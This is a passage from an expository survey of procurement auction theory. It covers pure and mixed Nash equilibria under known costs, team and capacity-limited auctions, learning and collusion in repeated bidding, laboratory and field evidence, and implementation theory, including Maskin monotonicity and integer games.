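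Demuynck, Herings and colleagues (2020) report in *Bertrand Competition with Asymmetric Costs* that there are infinitely many mixed equilibria of this kind and that nobody has described the full set. They propose a set of pure bids as the prediction instead. No firm can gain by moving outside the set, and from any bids outside it, a series of profitable changes leads arbitrarily close to it. With a bid ceiling and no bids below cost, the set for A and B consists of a bid of 12 by B and any bid from 11 to 12 by A. It excludes bids below 11 because A can earn 1 on average by tying with B at 12.

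### Why teams need a stronger condition

When a buyer hires teams, a PNE can be expensive because losing suppliers fail to coordinate. In another example from Immorlica and colleagues, supplier A can do the job alone at a cost of 1, B and C can do it together at a cost of 2 each, and D can do it alone at a cost of 6. If A bids just under 6 and the others bid 6 each, the bids form an ε-equilibrium. The buyer pays almost 6, although B and C could do the job for 4. (The paper gives the pair's cost as 2, which is the cost of one member.)

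B cannot break this equilibrium alone, because with C bidding 6, the pair would cost more than A even if B bid zero. The same is true of C. If both bid slightly less than 3, however, they would win and each earn almost 1. This does not depend on the tie-breaking rule. If A won all ties, bids of 6 by everyone would be an exact PNE.

Immorlica and colleagues therefore use strong ε-equilibrium, in which no group of suppliers can change its bids so that every member gains at least ε. They prove that one always exists in a first-price auction with a deterministic tie-breaking rule. Their proof starts from truthful bids and raises those of the cheapest team, S*, as far as the competition allows. The new bids xᵢ have the highest possible total subject to xᵢ ≥ cᵢ and, for every other feasible team S,

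(sum of xᵢ over members of S* outside S) ≤ (sum of cᵢ over members of S outside S*)

In the example, A can raise its bid to 4, the cost of hiring B and C. In the proof, A then lowers its bid by a small fraction of ε to avoid a tie. B, C and D bid their costs and cannot profit by bidding less. Any strong ε-equilibrium is also nearly efficient, because with n suppliers the winning team costs at most nε more than the cheapest team.

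A strong ε-equilibrium may not exist when ties are broken at random. For example, two suppliers with zero costs can always gain by both raising their bids to the same amount, more than twice the current higher bid. Under a deterministic tie-breaking rule, one of them would lose the tie and have no reason to agree.

The condition asks a lot of B and C. They must coordinate on lower bids, in a theory that usually assumes suppliers do not collude. Immorlica, Karger and colleagues, in *First-Price Path Auctions*, acknowledge that if B and C do not know each other's costs, neither may be willing to "blink first". They propose an auction that gives each losing supplier its own reason to bid close to cost. The buyer nearly always hires the cheapest team but occasionally picks another at random, and it pays small bonuses that depend on the bids. It sets the probabilities and bonuses so that the part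 of a losing supplier's expected profit that depends on its own bid b is proportional to

cb − b²/2

This is highest when b equals the supplier's cost c. B therefore wants to bid about 2 even if C still bids 6, and C has the same incentive. The price of the pair falls to about 4 without any agreement between B and C. To achieve this, the buyer has to pay the bonuses and occasionally choose a more expensive team, though it can keep both costs small.

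### Suppliers with limited capacity

Pure equilibria can also fail to exist when no supplier can do all the work alone. *Designing Electricity Auctions* (Fabra, von der Fehr and Harbord, 2004) studies two power companies that know each other's costs and the demand for electricity. Each company names one price for its whole capacity, up to a ceiling. The operator buys first from the company with the lower price and buys the rest from the other. In the pay-as-bid version, each company receives its own price for what it sells.

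Suppose A and B have costs of 10 and 12 per unit and can each produce 60 units. The price ceiling is 20 and demand is 100 units, so the company with the lower price sells 60 units and the other sells 40. If B has the higher price, its best choice is 20, which earns it 320. B earns more by undercutting A only if A's price is above 17.33; if A's price is below that, B asks for 20. But when B asks for 20, A wants to raise its own price to just under 20, and B then wants to undercut A again, so no pair of prices is a pure Nash equilibrium. Changing the tie-breaking rule or restricting prices to multiples of a small unit, such as a cent, would not help, because the companies stand to gain much more than a cent by changing their prices.

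A pure Nash equilibrium exists if demand is low enough. Both companies then ask for 12, and A supplies everything. This requires that A can meet all the demand and would not earn more by raising its price to the ceiling of 20 and selling only what B cannot produce. With demand of θ, A earns 2θ at a price of 12 and 10(θ − 60) at the ceiling, so it prefers 12 as long as θ is at most 75. But A's capacity is only 60, so in this case there is no pure equilibrium once demand exceeds 60.

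At a demand of 100, the only equilibrium is mixed. Both companies choose prices between 17.33 and 20, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. If F(b) is the probability that A's price is below b, B's expected profit must be the same 320 at every price it uses:

(b − 12) × [60 − 20F(b)] = 320

This gives F(b) = 3 − 16/(b − 12). The corresponding condition for A gives B's distribution, in which B asks for exactly 20 a fifth of the time. B asks for less than A about 39 percent of the time, and B then produces 20 units at a cost of 12 each that A could have produced at 10. The buyer pays about 18.55 per unit on average.

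Fabra and colleagues compare this with a uniform-price auction, in which both companies receive the highest accepted price. That auction does have pure equilibria at high demand. In one, B asks for the ceiling of 20 and A asks for 17. The buyer pays 20 for every unit, A sells all its capacity, and B earns 320, compared with only 300 if it undercut A. They prove that, whenever demand is high in this sense, the buyer pays less on average in the pay-as-bid auction. A buyer who ruled out auctions without a PNE would therefore choose the more expensive auction.

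The pay-as-bid equilibrium breaks down because each company can count on selling 40 units, however high its price. *Bertrand Networks* (2013) finds a similar effect among sellers that each set a single price for several markets. It proves that if even one seller in a connected network has a market to itself, no pure equilibrium exists, although a mixed one always does.

### Mixed equilibria with very high bids

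In the pure equilibria for a single job, the supplier with the lowest cost wins at a price no higher than the second-lowest cost. This result depends on considering only pure equilibria. Palazzotto and Cristi use very inefficient mixed equilibria as their worst cases, and the suppliers know all the costs in those too.

Suppose A and B have costs of 10 and 12, there is no limit on bids, and neither ever bids below 20. A is willing to randomize only if all the bids it uses give it the same expected profit. At 20, it wins for certain and earns 10. At a higher bid b, it wins only if B bids more than b, so the probability of that must satisfy

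(b − 10) × P(B bids above b) = 10

B earns 8 by bidding 20, and the same reasoning gives a condition on A's bids. The two distributions are therefore

P(B bids above b) = 10/(b − 10)

P(A bids above b) = 8/(b − 12)

Both probabilities equal 1 at b = 20 and fall towards zero as b rises. If both suppliers bid this way, neither can gain by choosing a different bid, because every bid of 20 or more earns A 10 and B 8 on average, and any lower bid is certain to win but earns less.

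A's chance of winning follows from multiplying the density of its bids by the probability that B bids more, and adding up over all possible bids:

∫ [8/(b − 12)²] × [10/(b − 10)] db = 5 − 20 ln(1.25) ≈ 0.537, with the integral running from 20 upward

A, the cheaper supplier, wins only about 54 percent of the time. The average price is about 28.93, which is the suppliers' combined profit of 18 plus the average cost of the work. No pure equilibrium has a price above 12.

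The lowest bid need not be 20. Any number above 12 gives another equilibrium for the same two suppliers:

| Lowest bid | A's chance of winning | Average price | Average social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 68% | 14.65 | 10.65 |
| 20 | 54% | 28.93 | 10.93 |
| 100 | 50% | 188.99 | 10.99 |

As the bids rise, the difference of 2 between the costs matters less, and each supplier's chance of winning approaches one half. Palazzotto and Cristi prove more generally that, with any number of suppliers, each wins about equally often if the lowest bid is high enough.

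Palazzotto and Cristi note that when all suppliers have the same cost, their bid distributions reduce to those in Baye and Morgan's *A folk theorem for one-shot Bertrand games* (1999). That paper shows that if there is no limit to what a monopolist could earn, competing firms can make any positive profit in a symmetric mixed equilibrium.

Limiting profits removes these equilibria, but ruling out dominated bids does not, because all the bids are above cost. Kartik (2010), in *A Note on Undominated Bertrand Equilibria*, studies two firms with different costs and a finite maximum monopoly profit. In every equilibrium without dominated prices, the cheaper firm serves the whole market at the other's cost. A firm charging close to the highest price in use almost always loses, so if its profit from winning is limited, its average profit is close to zero. The cheaper firm could do better by charging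 its rival's cost. Without a limit, a large enough profit can make up for a small chance of winning. In the example above, A wins only 1 percent of the time with a bid of 1,010, but earns 1,000 when it does.

A bid cap provides such a limit. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016) prove in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* that when a first-price auction sells an item to bidders who know one another's values, every correlated equilibrium has the same outcomes as some mixture of pure equilibria. Correlated equilibria include all mixed equilibria. By the earlier translation from buying to selling, the theorem also applies to procurement with a bid cap. If the buyer refuses bids above 20, A always wins at a price from 10 to 12, whether or not the suppliers randomize.

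In principle, a cap of 1,000,000 would be just as effective, but only if suppliers respond to tiny gains. Suppose A and B keep the bidding plans above but bid the cap whenever a plan calls for more, with ties broken by a coin toss. A bid at the cap earns A 5 on average instead of 10, but A makes such a bid less than once in 100,000 auctions. Neither supplier could raise its average profit by even 0.0001 by bidding differently, so the plans are an ε-equilibrium for a very small ε. A theorist who uses ε-equilibria to deal with ties cannot consistently ignore this one. With a cap of 40, however, A could gain about 1.43 by changing its plan. A buyer who wants to rule out such outcomes should therefore set a cap not far above the likely costs.

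### What a designer must prove

A designer who requires DSIC can use the general test and payment formula described earlier, but one who relies on PNE must analyse each combination of allocation and payment rules separately.

The designer must first prove that a PNE exists. This can fail even for simple rules. Suppose a buyer divides a job between A and B in inverse proportion to their bids and pays each its bid per unit of work. If their bids are a and b, A's share is b/(a + b) and its profit is

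(a − 10) × b/(a + b)

A's profit always increases with its bid a, because its price rises faster than its share falls. The same is true for B, so both suppliers always want to bid more and there is no equilibrium. Garimidi and colleagues avoid this problem with a rule under which a supplier's share falls more steeply as its bid rises. They show that each supplier's profit then has a single peak, and that exactly one division of the work is consistent with every supplier maximizing its profit, so there is exactly one PNE.

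If there are several equilibria, the designer needs a bound that covers all of them, unless there is a reason to expect suppliers to reach the cheapest or most efficient one. The team example has one equilibrium at a price of almost 6 and another at about 4, and the definition of PNE gives no reason to expect the lower price.

The designer also needs a reason to disregard mixed equilibria. Garimidi and colleagues define the price of anarchy only over pure equilibria, so their bounds do not rule out an inefficient mixed equilibrium. Immorlica and colleagues do give a reason. They want suppliers to be able to see one another's bids, for example as posted prices, and a supplier that has seen a rival's bid can respond to it directly. This argument does not apply to sealed bids.

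For sealed bids, the designer could try to prove that mixing makes no difference, as Feldman and colleagues do for a single item. *Price Competition in Online Combinatorial Markets* (2014) shows that the effect of mixing can depend on the setting. It considers one buyer and several vendors, each pricing a different product. An efficient pure equilibrium always exists, and it is essentially the only pure equilibrium if extra products add less value the more the buyer already has. The uniqueness result extends to mixed equilibria if the buyer treats the products as substitutes, which is a stricter condition.

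Mixed equilibria can be inefficient even when every pure equilibrium is efficient. Hassidim and colleagues construct auctions of m items that have efficient pure equilibria but also a mixed equilibrium whose welfare is only on the order of 1/√m of the best possible.

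## Why known costs lead analysts to pure Nash equilibria

Even if an auction has an efficient pure-strategy Nash equilibrium (PNE), a buyer needs a reason to expect suppliers to play it. The usual reason comes from research on search advertising. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) studied how Google and Yahoo sold advertisements alongside their search results. Advertisers bid an amount per click, and higher bidders got better positions. Each advertiser paid the next-highest bid, so truthful bidding was not a dominant strategy, and Edelman and colleagues needed another way to predict the bids.

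### The learning argument

An advertiser could change its bid at any time, and each bid applied to every search until the advertiser changed it. Edelman and colleagues treat all values as common knowledge because they assume that advertisers start with private values and gradually learn one another's. They then ask which bids could be stable. An advertiser that could gain by changing its bid would do so, so stable bids must be best replies to one another, and therefore a PNE of a single auction with known values.

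Garimidi and colleagues apply this reasoning to procurement. Many blockchain protocols buy the same kind of work repeatedly in auctions with public bids, so suppliers may learn one another's costs over time. Some costs could also become public directly. Garimidi and colleagues mention a website that collects data on the computing work needed to prove that a block of Ethereum transactions is valid. This work costs an estimated five cents per block.

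The argument is that repeated auctions with public bids reveal costs, and suppliers who know all the costs can work out their best replies. Bids then settle only where no supplier wants to change its bid. Since suppliers can see one another's steady bids, there is also little reason to model those bids as random.

Garimidi and colleagues acknowledge that the results would differ if suppliers had a prior about one another's costs and played a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, and they leave that case as an open problem. For search advertising, Lucier, Paes Leme and Tardos have studied the seller's revenue both when values are known and in a Bayesian setting.

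### What public bids reveal

Public bids do not always reveal costs. If supplier A's cost is 10 and supplier B's is 12, A bids about 12 in the usual equilibrium of a first-price auction. A would bid the same if its cost were 5 or 11, so B could see A win repeatedly at that price without learning A's cost.

However, to find its best reply, B needs to know only its own cost, the auction rules and A's current bid, not A's cost. Steady bids should therefore form a PNE even if costs stay private, as long as suppliers can see one another's bids and expect them not to change.

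Edelman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a second model of how bids might settle. Each advertiser knows its own value and the distribution of the others' values, and the price rises as advertisers drop out one by one. This game has a unique equilibrium in continuous strategies, in which advertisers earn what they would under the VCG mechanism. No advertiser would want to change its strategy after learning the others' values, so the equilibrium does not depend on the distribution.

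In some auctions, bids depend on the bidder's own cost. Under one of Garimidi and colleagues' rules for dividing a job, a rival could infer each supplier's cost from the equilibrium bids and shares. But the rival would have to assume that the bids were already in equilibrium.

Suppliers that expect their bids to reveal their costs may also distort those bids, which economists call signal jamming. Suppose A and B compete in two first-price auctions. A's cost is 10, and A knows only that B's cost is either 12 or 16. In the first auction, A bids just under 12, so B cannot win at a profit. B, whose cost is 12, therefore loses nothing by bidding 16. If A concludes that B's cost is 16, it will bid just under 16 in the second auction. B can then undercut A and earn almost 4, and the job costs society 12 instead of 10. If A expects B to do this, it will learn less from B's first bid.

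### Knowing costs without knowing bids

Suppliers who know each other's costs may still be wrong about each other's bids. Suppose it is common knowledge that A's cost is 10, B's cost is 12, and both suppliers maximize profit. Bids are in whole cents, the buyer refuses bids above 20, and A wins ties. B might bid 13.99 because it expects A to bid 14. A would bid 14 if it expected B to bid 14, and B would bid 14 if it expected A to bid 14.01. This chain of expectations continues up to the ceiling of 20. B could bid 20 if it expected A to bid 12, because it could not win at a profit and would lose no money by bidding 20. A would bid 12 if it expected B to bid 12.

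Every bid in the chain is a best reply to some other bid in it, so common knowledge of costs and rationality does not rule out any of these bids. If A expects B to bid 12 while B expects A to bid 14, A bids 12 and B bids 13.99. These bids are not a PNE, because A could have won with the higher bid of 13.99.

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) examines what players must know for their choices to form an equilibrium. In the simplest case, all the players are rational, know their own payoffs and know what the others will choose. Their choices must then form a Nash equilibrium, because each is a best reply to the others. The players do not need to know one another's payoffs, or whether the others know their choices.

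If players do not know one another's choices, each has a conjecture, which is a probability distribution over what the others will do. Aumann and Brandenburger prove two theorems about when these conjectures form a Nash equilibrium:

- **Two players:** The payoffs, the players' rationality and their conjectures must be mutual knowledge. In a procurement auction, each supplier must know the other's cost, know that the other maximizes profit, and know what the other expects it to bid. The last condition fails in the example, since A does not know that B expects it to bid 14.
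- **Three or more players:** The players must also have a common prior, and their conjectures must be common knowledge. One reason is that two suppliers may disagree about a third. A might expect C to bid 15 while B expects C to bid 18. Payoffs and rationality still need only be mutual knowledge.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because players can end up in equilibrium by accident. Aumann and Brandenburger show with examples that the conditions no longer guarantee equilibrium if any one of them is dropped or greatly weakened.

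Common knowledge of costs, the standard assumption in this part of auction theory, is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for suppliers to play a PNE. Knowing one another's bids is more important. Suppliers might learn these from a public record of steady bids, but not from a one-time sealed auction, even if they knew all the costs.

In Aumann and Brandenburger's main results, each player makes a definite choice, and a mixed strategy describes the other players' uncertainty about it. A mixed equilibrium may therefore describe what rivals expect when they cannot see a firm's bid, even if real firms do not choose bids at random. The objection to mixed equilibria that firms do not randomize is much stronger when bids are public and steady, because rivals then have little to be uncertain about.

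### When bids do not settle

The learning argument shows only that if bids settle, they settle at a PNE. Edelman and colleagues describe an earlier auction in which bids did not settle. In 1997, the company Overture began selling search advertisements in a first-price auction, where advertisers paid their own bids and could change them frequently.

In an example with two ad positions, the top one gets 200 clicks an hour and the lower one gets 100. Three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The second advertiser bids $2.01 to beat the third, and the first bids $2.02 to take the top position. The second then bids $2.03, and the two keep outbidding each other. Once bids reach about $3, the second advertiser would do better to drop back to $2.01 and accept the lower position. The first can then drop back to $2.02, and the cycle begins again.

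The same can happen in procurement. Suppose a buyer gives two-thirds of a job to the lowest bidder and one-third to the second-lowest, and pays each its own bid per unit of work. If bidders A, B and C have costs of 10, 12 and 15 per unit and C bids 15, A and B will undercut each other from just under 15 down to about 13.50. B then prefers to raise its bid back to just under 15 and take the smaller share, and A raises its bid too.

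According to Edelman and colleagues, such auctions lead advertisers to spend money on software that changes their bids automatically. If only the first advertiser had fast software, the second could not keep the top position and would keep its bid at $2.01. The seller would then receive only about $2 per click, even if the top two advertisers valued clicks at much more.

Bids can also move away from a PNE after reaching it. In the whole-cent equilibrium with A at 12.00 and B at 12.01, B loses nothing by bidding 20 instead. A's best reply is then 19.99, and the undercutting starts again.

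### Collusion in repeated auctions

Repetition gives suppliers time to learn, but also lets them reward and punish one another. Results known as folk theorems show that patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes in a repeated game. Edelman and colleagues study a single advertising auction partly because a repeated one would have an extremely large set of equilibria. They argue that most of the other equilibria require complicated strategies. Advertisers could use software to carry these out, but search engines had to authorize the software and would be unlikely to allow collusion that greatly reduced their revenue.

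These reasons are less convincing for a small procurement market. Suppose A and B, with costs of 10 and 12, are the only suppliers in a monthly first-price auction with a ceiling of 20. They alternate months, with one bidding 20 while the other stays out. If either breaks the pattern, both switch permanently to the one-shot equilibrium, in which A wins at 12.

A would be most tempted to cheat in a month when it is supposed to stay out. It could win at just under 20 and earn almost 10, but afterward it would earn only 2 a month instead of 10 every other month. A does better to cooperate if a dollar next month is worth at least 73 cents to it today, and B does better if it is worth at least 62 cents. The strategy is simple, and the public bids that help suppliers learn also make cheating easy to detect.

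The buyer pays 20 every month, a price that cannot occur in any PNE of the single auction. A second-price auction with the same ceiling would not prevent this, because a lone bidder would also receive 20. Truthful bidding is dominant within each auction, but not in a series where suppliers can respond to earlier bids. Collusion is therefore a problem for both solution concepts.

Differences in cost may not protect the buyer either. *Collusion in experimental Bertrand duopolies with convex costs* reports an experiment in which pairs of firms set prices repeatedly, with varying differences between their costs. If anything, unequal costs helped the firms coordinate on higher prices.

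### Why give up dominant strategies?

Garimidi and colleagues could have kept the DSIC requirement when costs are known, since a dominant strategy stays dominant. They relax it so that they can use rules that don't satisfy it.

One reason is that bidders can use false identities, known as Sybils in computer science. In the earlier network example, links P and Q cost 3 and 4 and together compete with link R, which costs 10. Suppose one firm owns both P and Q. If it enters a VCG auction as a single bidder, it bids 7 and receives its threshold payment of 10. If it poses as two firms, it receives 6 for P and 7 for Q, or 13 in total. In a first-price auction, the firm would receive the sum of its bids either way, and could not win with a total above R's bid. Ordinary buyers can check who is bidding, but many blockchain protocols let anyone take part without proving who they are.

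Another reason is simplicity. When a buyer divides a job smoothly among suppliers, DSIC payments depend on an area under a curve. Garimidi and colleagues expect this to require numerical approximations and complicated code, and they doubt that suppliers would understand that truthful bidding was best. Paying each supplier its bid for the share of work it receives is much easier to explain. Another mechanism from Garimidi and colleagues, a contest for a fixed reward, also lets the buyer control its spending.

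Edelman and colleagues suggest similar reasons why search engines did not switch to VCG. The mechanism would have been hard to explain to advertisers, costly to introduce and uncertain in its effect on revenue. With values of $10, $4 and $2, truthful bids happen to be an equilibrium of the auction Google and Yahoo used and bring in $1,000 an hour, while VCG would bring in $800.

More generally, Edelman and colleagues prove that the search engine earns at least as much as under VCG in every locally envy-free equilibrium, meaning that no advertiser would gain by swapping bids with the one just above it. They consider only these equilibria because, they argue, an advertiser who would gain from the swap could push up its rival's price until the rival gave up its position.

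The guarantee is weaker without that restriction. Lucier and colleagues show that in any Nash equilibrium with known values, the auction earns at least half of VCG's revenue excluding one participant's payment. Norman (2021), in *Evolutionary stability in the generalized second-price auction*, argues for a different restriction, based on whether a pattern of bidding would survive if a few players bid differently. A designer who relies on PNE may therefore also have to defend a choice among equilibria.

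A pure Nash equilibrium (PNE) is a more credible prediction when suppliers know each other's costs and can see each other's bids. The buyer can then require only a PNE, which is a weaker condition than dominant strategies, but can still choose to require dominant strategies.

### Experiments with known values and costs

Suppliers may know some rivals' costs but not others'. Kim and Che, in *Asymmetric information about rivals' types in standard auctions*, show that this makes first-price auctions inefficient, while second-price auctions remain efficient.

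Suppose four suppliers have costs of 10, 12, 13 and 19, drawn independently and uniformly from 10 to 20. The suppliers with costs of 10 and 19 know each other's costs, as do those with costs of 12 and 13. In equilibrium, the cheaper supplier in each pair bids its cost plus a third of the difference between that cost and 20, or its partner's cost if that is lower. The supplier with a cost of 10 therefore bids 13.33. The supplier with a cost of 12 would otherwise bid 14.67, but its partner's cost is 13, so it bids 13 and wins. The supplier with a cost of 10 would have won if every supplier had known all the costs, or only its own.

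Andreoni, Che and Kim (2007) tested the theory in a paper of the same title, using auctions in which subjects bought an imaginary item. They recruited 80 students, half for first-price and half for second-price auctions. In each of 30 rounds, the members of each group of four received values between 0 and 100 and bid three times with the same values. They first knew only their own value, then also one rival's, and finally everybody's. They saw no results until the end of the round.

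In the first-price auctions with all values known, the bidder with the highest value should bid the second-highest value or one unit more. About 61 percent of bids by highest-value bidders did so, while 27 percent were higher and 12 percent were lower. The bidder with the second-highest value should not bid above their own value, and about 92 percent of bids by these bidders met this condition.

Information about rivals should not have affected bids in the second-price auctions, but the share of truthful bids fell from 77 percent when subjects knew only their own values to 66 percent when they knew one rival's and 58 percent when they knew every rival's. Andreoni and colleagues attribute part of this to spite. Of the 40 subjects in these auctions, 24 said they had bid above their value, and half of those said they wanted to reduce the winner's earnings. In procurement, a spiteful B who knew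 that A's cost was 10 could bid 10.50 instead of 12. A would then receive 1.50 less, and B would run little risk of winning.

When all values were known, about 67 percent of the highest-value bidders in the second-price auctions bid truthfully, and 61 percent followed the equilibrium in the first-price auctions. The dominant strategy therefore predicted bids only slightly better than the Nash equilibrium did.

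Other experiments concern sellers who set prices and know one another's costs. *Bertrand competition with asymmetric costs: Experimental evidence* (2012) supports the prediction that the lower-cost of two sellers will set a price close to the other's cost. Dugar and Mitra (2009) varied the difference between the two costs in *The Size of the Cost Asymmetry and Bertrand Competition* and found that average prices were further above the predicted level when the difference was smaller.

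One possible explanation is that the cheaper seller has less to lose by bidding high when the two costs are close. If A's cost is 10 and B's is 12, A can earn 2 for certain by bidding 12. A bid of 14 would earn A 4 if it won, so A should take the risk only if it expects to win at least half the time. If A's cost were 11.90, it would earn only 0.10 by bidding 12, and a bid of 14 would be worthwhile with just a 5 percent chance of winning.

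The number of sellers also matters, although a third supplier with a higher cost does not affect the PNE price of a single job. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists five studies, including one by Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000), in which markets with two price-setting sellers were less competitive and more profitable. It also cites Horstmann and colleagues' (2018) meta-analysis, which found more tacit collusion with two sellers than with three or four. A buyer with only two suppliers should therefore be cautious about relying on the equilibrium price.

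The equilibrium may also predict sellers' behavior less accurately if they choose when to act as well as what to charge. Fonseca (2019) ran an experiment in which two firms with different costs and slightly different products could set their prices early or late. Between 40 and 57 percent of the observations fitted the equilibrium, depending on the version of the game.

### Evidence from real markets

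Researchers have little direct evidence on how much procurement bidders know about one another's costs. Andreoni and colleagues studied bidding in a laboratory partly because researchers are unlikely to know what real bidders know about their rivals. They suggest that established firms probably know more about one another than about newcomers, which would put many real auctions between private and commonly known costs.

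In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis estimate that the costs of adapting highway paving contracts when plans change average about 10 percent of the winning bid. The distortions from private information and local market power are much smaller. This is some indirect evidence that paving firms may know a lot about one another's costs, but strong competition could also keep the distortions small. For example, with ten suppliers whose costs are private and uniform between 10 and 20, a supplier with a cost of 10 would bid only 11.

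The clearest field evidence on learning comes from the British electricity system. *Just starting out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2017) studies the market for frequency response, a service in which power stations quickly adjust their output to balance supply and demand. Until November 2005, the grid operator, National Grid, bought this service at a fixed price. After that, power stations submitted a new bid each month, and National Grid paid each one the price it had bid.

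At first, some firms experimented, some followed the market leader, and others left their bids unchanged for months. The average price doubled within a year. Competition later brought down the highest bids, and after three and a half to four years the market settled close to a Nash equilibrium with complete information. Bids then stayed near the equilibrium despite small changes in the market.

Doraszelski and colleagues found that before bids settled, equilibrium predicted them less well than models in which firms based their expectations on rivals' recent bids and gradually learned about demand. After bids settled, equilibrium predicted them about as well as the best of these learning models.

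This supports the claim that repeated bidding can lead to a Nash equilibrium, but the bidding took more than 40 rounds to get there, in a market where demand and the set of firms were fairly stable. Firms were also learning about demand, so the study does not show that they learned one another's costs. National Grid did not always choose the lowest bid, because power stations differed in precision and available capacity. A small price cut therefore did not win all the business. This may have made it easier for bids to settle than in an auction for a single job.

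Doraszelski and colleagues cite two other electricity studies that found different patterns. In Texas, Hortaçsu and Puller found that firms with a lot at stake bid close to optimally, while small firms did not. In England and Wales, Sweeting found evidence of tacit collusion between the two largest generators in the late 1990s.

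## Designing rules when suppliers know costs that the buyer does not

If suppliers know each other's costs, the buyer could ask each one to report its rival's cost. Suppose supplier A has a cost of 10 and supplier B has a cost of 12, and each can report any figure up to 20. The buyer gives the job to the supplier with the lower reported cost and pays it that figure. If the reports are equal, the supplier with the lower actual cost gets the job.

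If both tell the truth, A gets the job at 10 and makes no profit. A could change its report about B, but it would still either get the job at 10 or lose it. B could win by reporting more than 12 for A, but it would then be paid 12, which only covers its cost. Neither supplier can gain from a different report, so the truthful reports are a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium (PNE). The buyer pays 2 less than in a second-price auction.

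But A and B could also both report 20. A then wins the tie and earns 10. It would lose the job if it reported less for B. B earns nothing and cannot win, because it cannot report more than 20 for A. These reports are also a PNE, and the buyer pays 20.

A gets the job in every PNE of this game, but the price can be anything from 10 to 20. There is little reason to expect the truthful equilibrium, because A never does worse by reporting 20 for B instead of 12, and does better if B reports more than 12 for A.

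### Why one good equilibrium is not enough

A buyer could aim for rules with at least one good equilibrium, or for rules under which every equilibrium is good. Economists call the second, more demanding aim full implementation. A mechanism fully implements the buyer's goal if, for every possible list of costs, its equilibrium outcomes are exactly those the buyer considers acceptable.

*Implementation Theory* shows that making truth-telling a PNE achieves little. With three or more suppliers, the buyer can ask each of them for everybody's costs and ignore a single report that differs from the rest. No supplier can then change the result alone, so it is a PNE for all of them to tell the truth, but also for all of them to tell the same lie.

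### Maskin monotonicity

The economist Eric Maskin found a condition that any goal must satisfy if a mechanism is to fully implement it in Nash equilibrium. Suppose the buyer wants outcome a at one list of costs, and the costs then change without making any supplier prefer an outcome to a that it did not prefer to a before. The buyer must still want a.

In symbols, let f(θ) be the outcome the buyer wants when the list of costs is θ, and let uᵢ(a, θ) be supplier i's utility from outcome a. The goal f is monotonic if, whenever f(θ) = a and

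uᵢ(a, θ) ≥ uᵢ(b, θ) implies uᵢ(a, θ′) ≥ uᵢ(b, θ′) for every supplier i and every outcome b,

it is also true that f(θ′) = a.

No mechanism can fully implement in Nash equilibrium the goal of paying the cheapest supplier exactly its cost. Suppose supplier A's cost is 10 and supplier B's is 12. A mechanism that achieved the goal would have a PNE in which A does the job for 10 and cannot gain by changing its message. If A's cost then falls to 9, its profit from doing the whole job rises by 1 and its profit from any other outcome rises by at most 1, so A still cannot gain by changing its message. B's incentives are unchanged. The same messages are therefore still a PNE in which A receives 10, although the buyer now wants to pay 9.

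The second-price rule also fails the condition. If B's cost rises from 12 to 13, A doing the job for 12 must remain an equilibrium outcome, but the second-price rule sets a price of 13. This is consistent with the unwanted equilibria of the second-price auction described earlier.

Monotonicity severely restricts a buyer who wants one definite price for each list of costs. Suppose costs can be anything from 0 to 20, the buyer always wants the cheapest supplier, and no supplier may lose money. Under monotonicity, if A gets the job, lowering A's cost or raising B's cannot change the outcome, so A's price must be the same at every list of costs where A gets the job. That price must be at least 20, since A might be the cheapest supplier with a cost of almost 20.

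The buyer can pay less if it accepts a range of prices. One such goal is for the cheapest supplier to do the job at any price from its own cost to the second-lowest cost. This goal is monotonic because the range only widens when the winner's cost falls or the second-lowest cost rises. The prices in this range are the PNE prices of a first-price auction in which ties go to the cheapest supplier.

Maskin's *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999), which first circulated in 1977, proves that monotonicity is also sufficient if there are at least three participants and the goal satisfies "no veto power". This means that the designer must accept any outcome that all participants, or all but one, like best. The condition holds automatically if suppliers compete for a fixed budget, because no two of them agree on the best outcome.

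With only two suppliers, a buyer who hears conflicting reports cannot tell which supplier lied. According to *Implementation Theory*, this matters less in most economic settings, where the designer can find an outcome that deters both from lying, such as giving neither anything.

### Integer games

The general proofs use a mechanism that nobody would expect to see in practice. In a version that *Implementation Theory* describes, each supplier names an outcome, a list of costs and a whole number. Leaving out some details, the rules are:

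- **Everyone agrees:** If the outcome is acceptable for the costs they report, the buyer carries it out.
- **One supplier objects:** It gets the outcome it asks for, but only if it would not have preferred that outcome had the others' report been true.
- **Several suppliers disagree:** The one that named the highest number gets its favourite outcome.

Suppose A, B and C have costs of 10, 12 and 15, but they all report that these costs are 10, 18 and 20 and propose that A do the job for 17. B can object by asking for the job at 16. If B's cost were 18, it would lose 2 at that price, so the buyer can take the request as evidence that the report is false. B gets the job and earns 4. In a first-price auction, B could object the same way by bidding 16.

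The third rule, called an integer game, prevents unwanted equilibria in which several suppliers disagree. There is no highest number, so any supplier that isn't getting its favourite outcome can name a higher one.

Matthew Jackson criticized such mechanisms in 1992 and proposed considering only bounded ones, in which every dominated strategy is dominated by one that is not itself dominated. An integer game can be unbounded because announcing 7 may dominate announcing 6, 8 may dominate 7, and so on without end. The theory then rules out bad outcomes only because the suppliers have no best choice, and it does not predict what they would do. The same problem arose in first-price auctions with random ties, where theorists treated it as a defect of the model.

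The buyer could limit the numbers, add them up and use the remainder after division to pick the winner. But *Implementation Theory* notes that this version can have mixed equilibria with unwanted outcomes. Maskin's modified mechanism removes these equilibria, but it again puts no limit on the numbers.

The buyer can also use lotteries to implement a goal approximately. Suppose A gets 99 percent of the job, or a 99 percent chance of it, at a rate of 10 for the whole job. If A's cost falls from 10 to 9, A would accept the last 1 percent at a rate of 9.50, which it would have refused before. A now ranks the original outcome below one it used to rank lower, so monotonicity no longer requires the buyer to keep the original outcome. Almost any goal can be approximately implemented this way. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux (2012), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, object that the lottery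 may occasionally produce a very inefficient or unfair outcome, which the designer must then carry out.

### Sequential mechanisms

A buyer can also reach goals that are not monotonic by having suppliers act in turn. The solution concept is then subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each supplier's plan must be a best reply from every point in the game onward. This rules out threats a supplier would not want to carry out.

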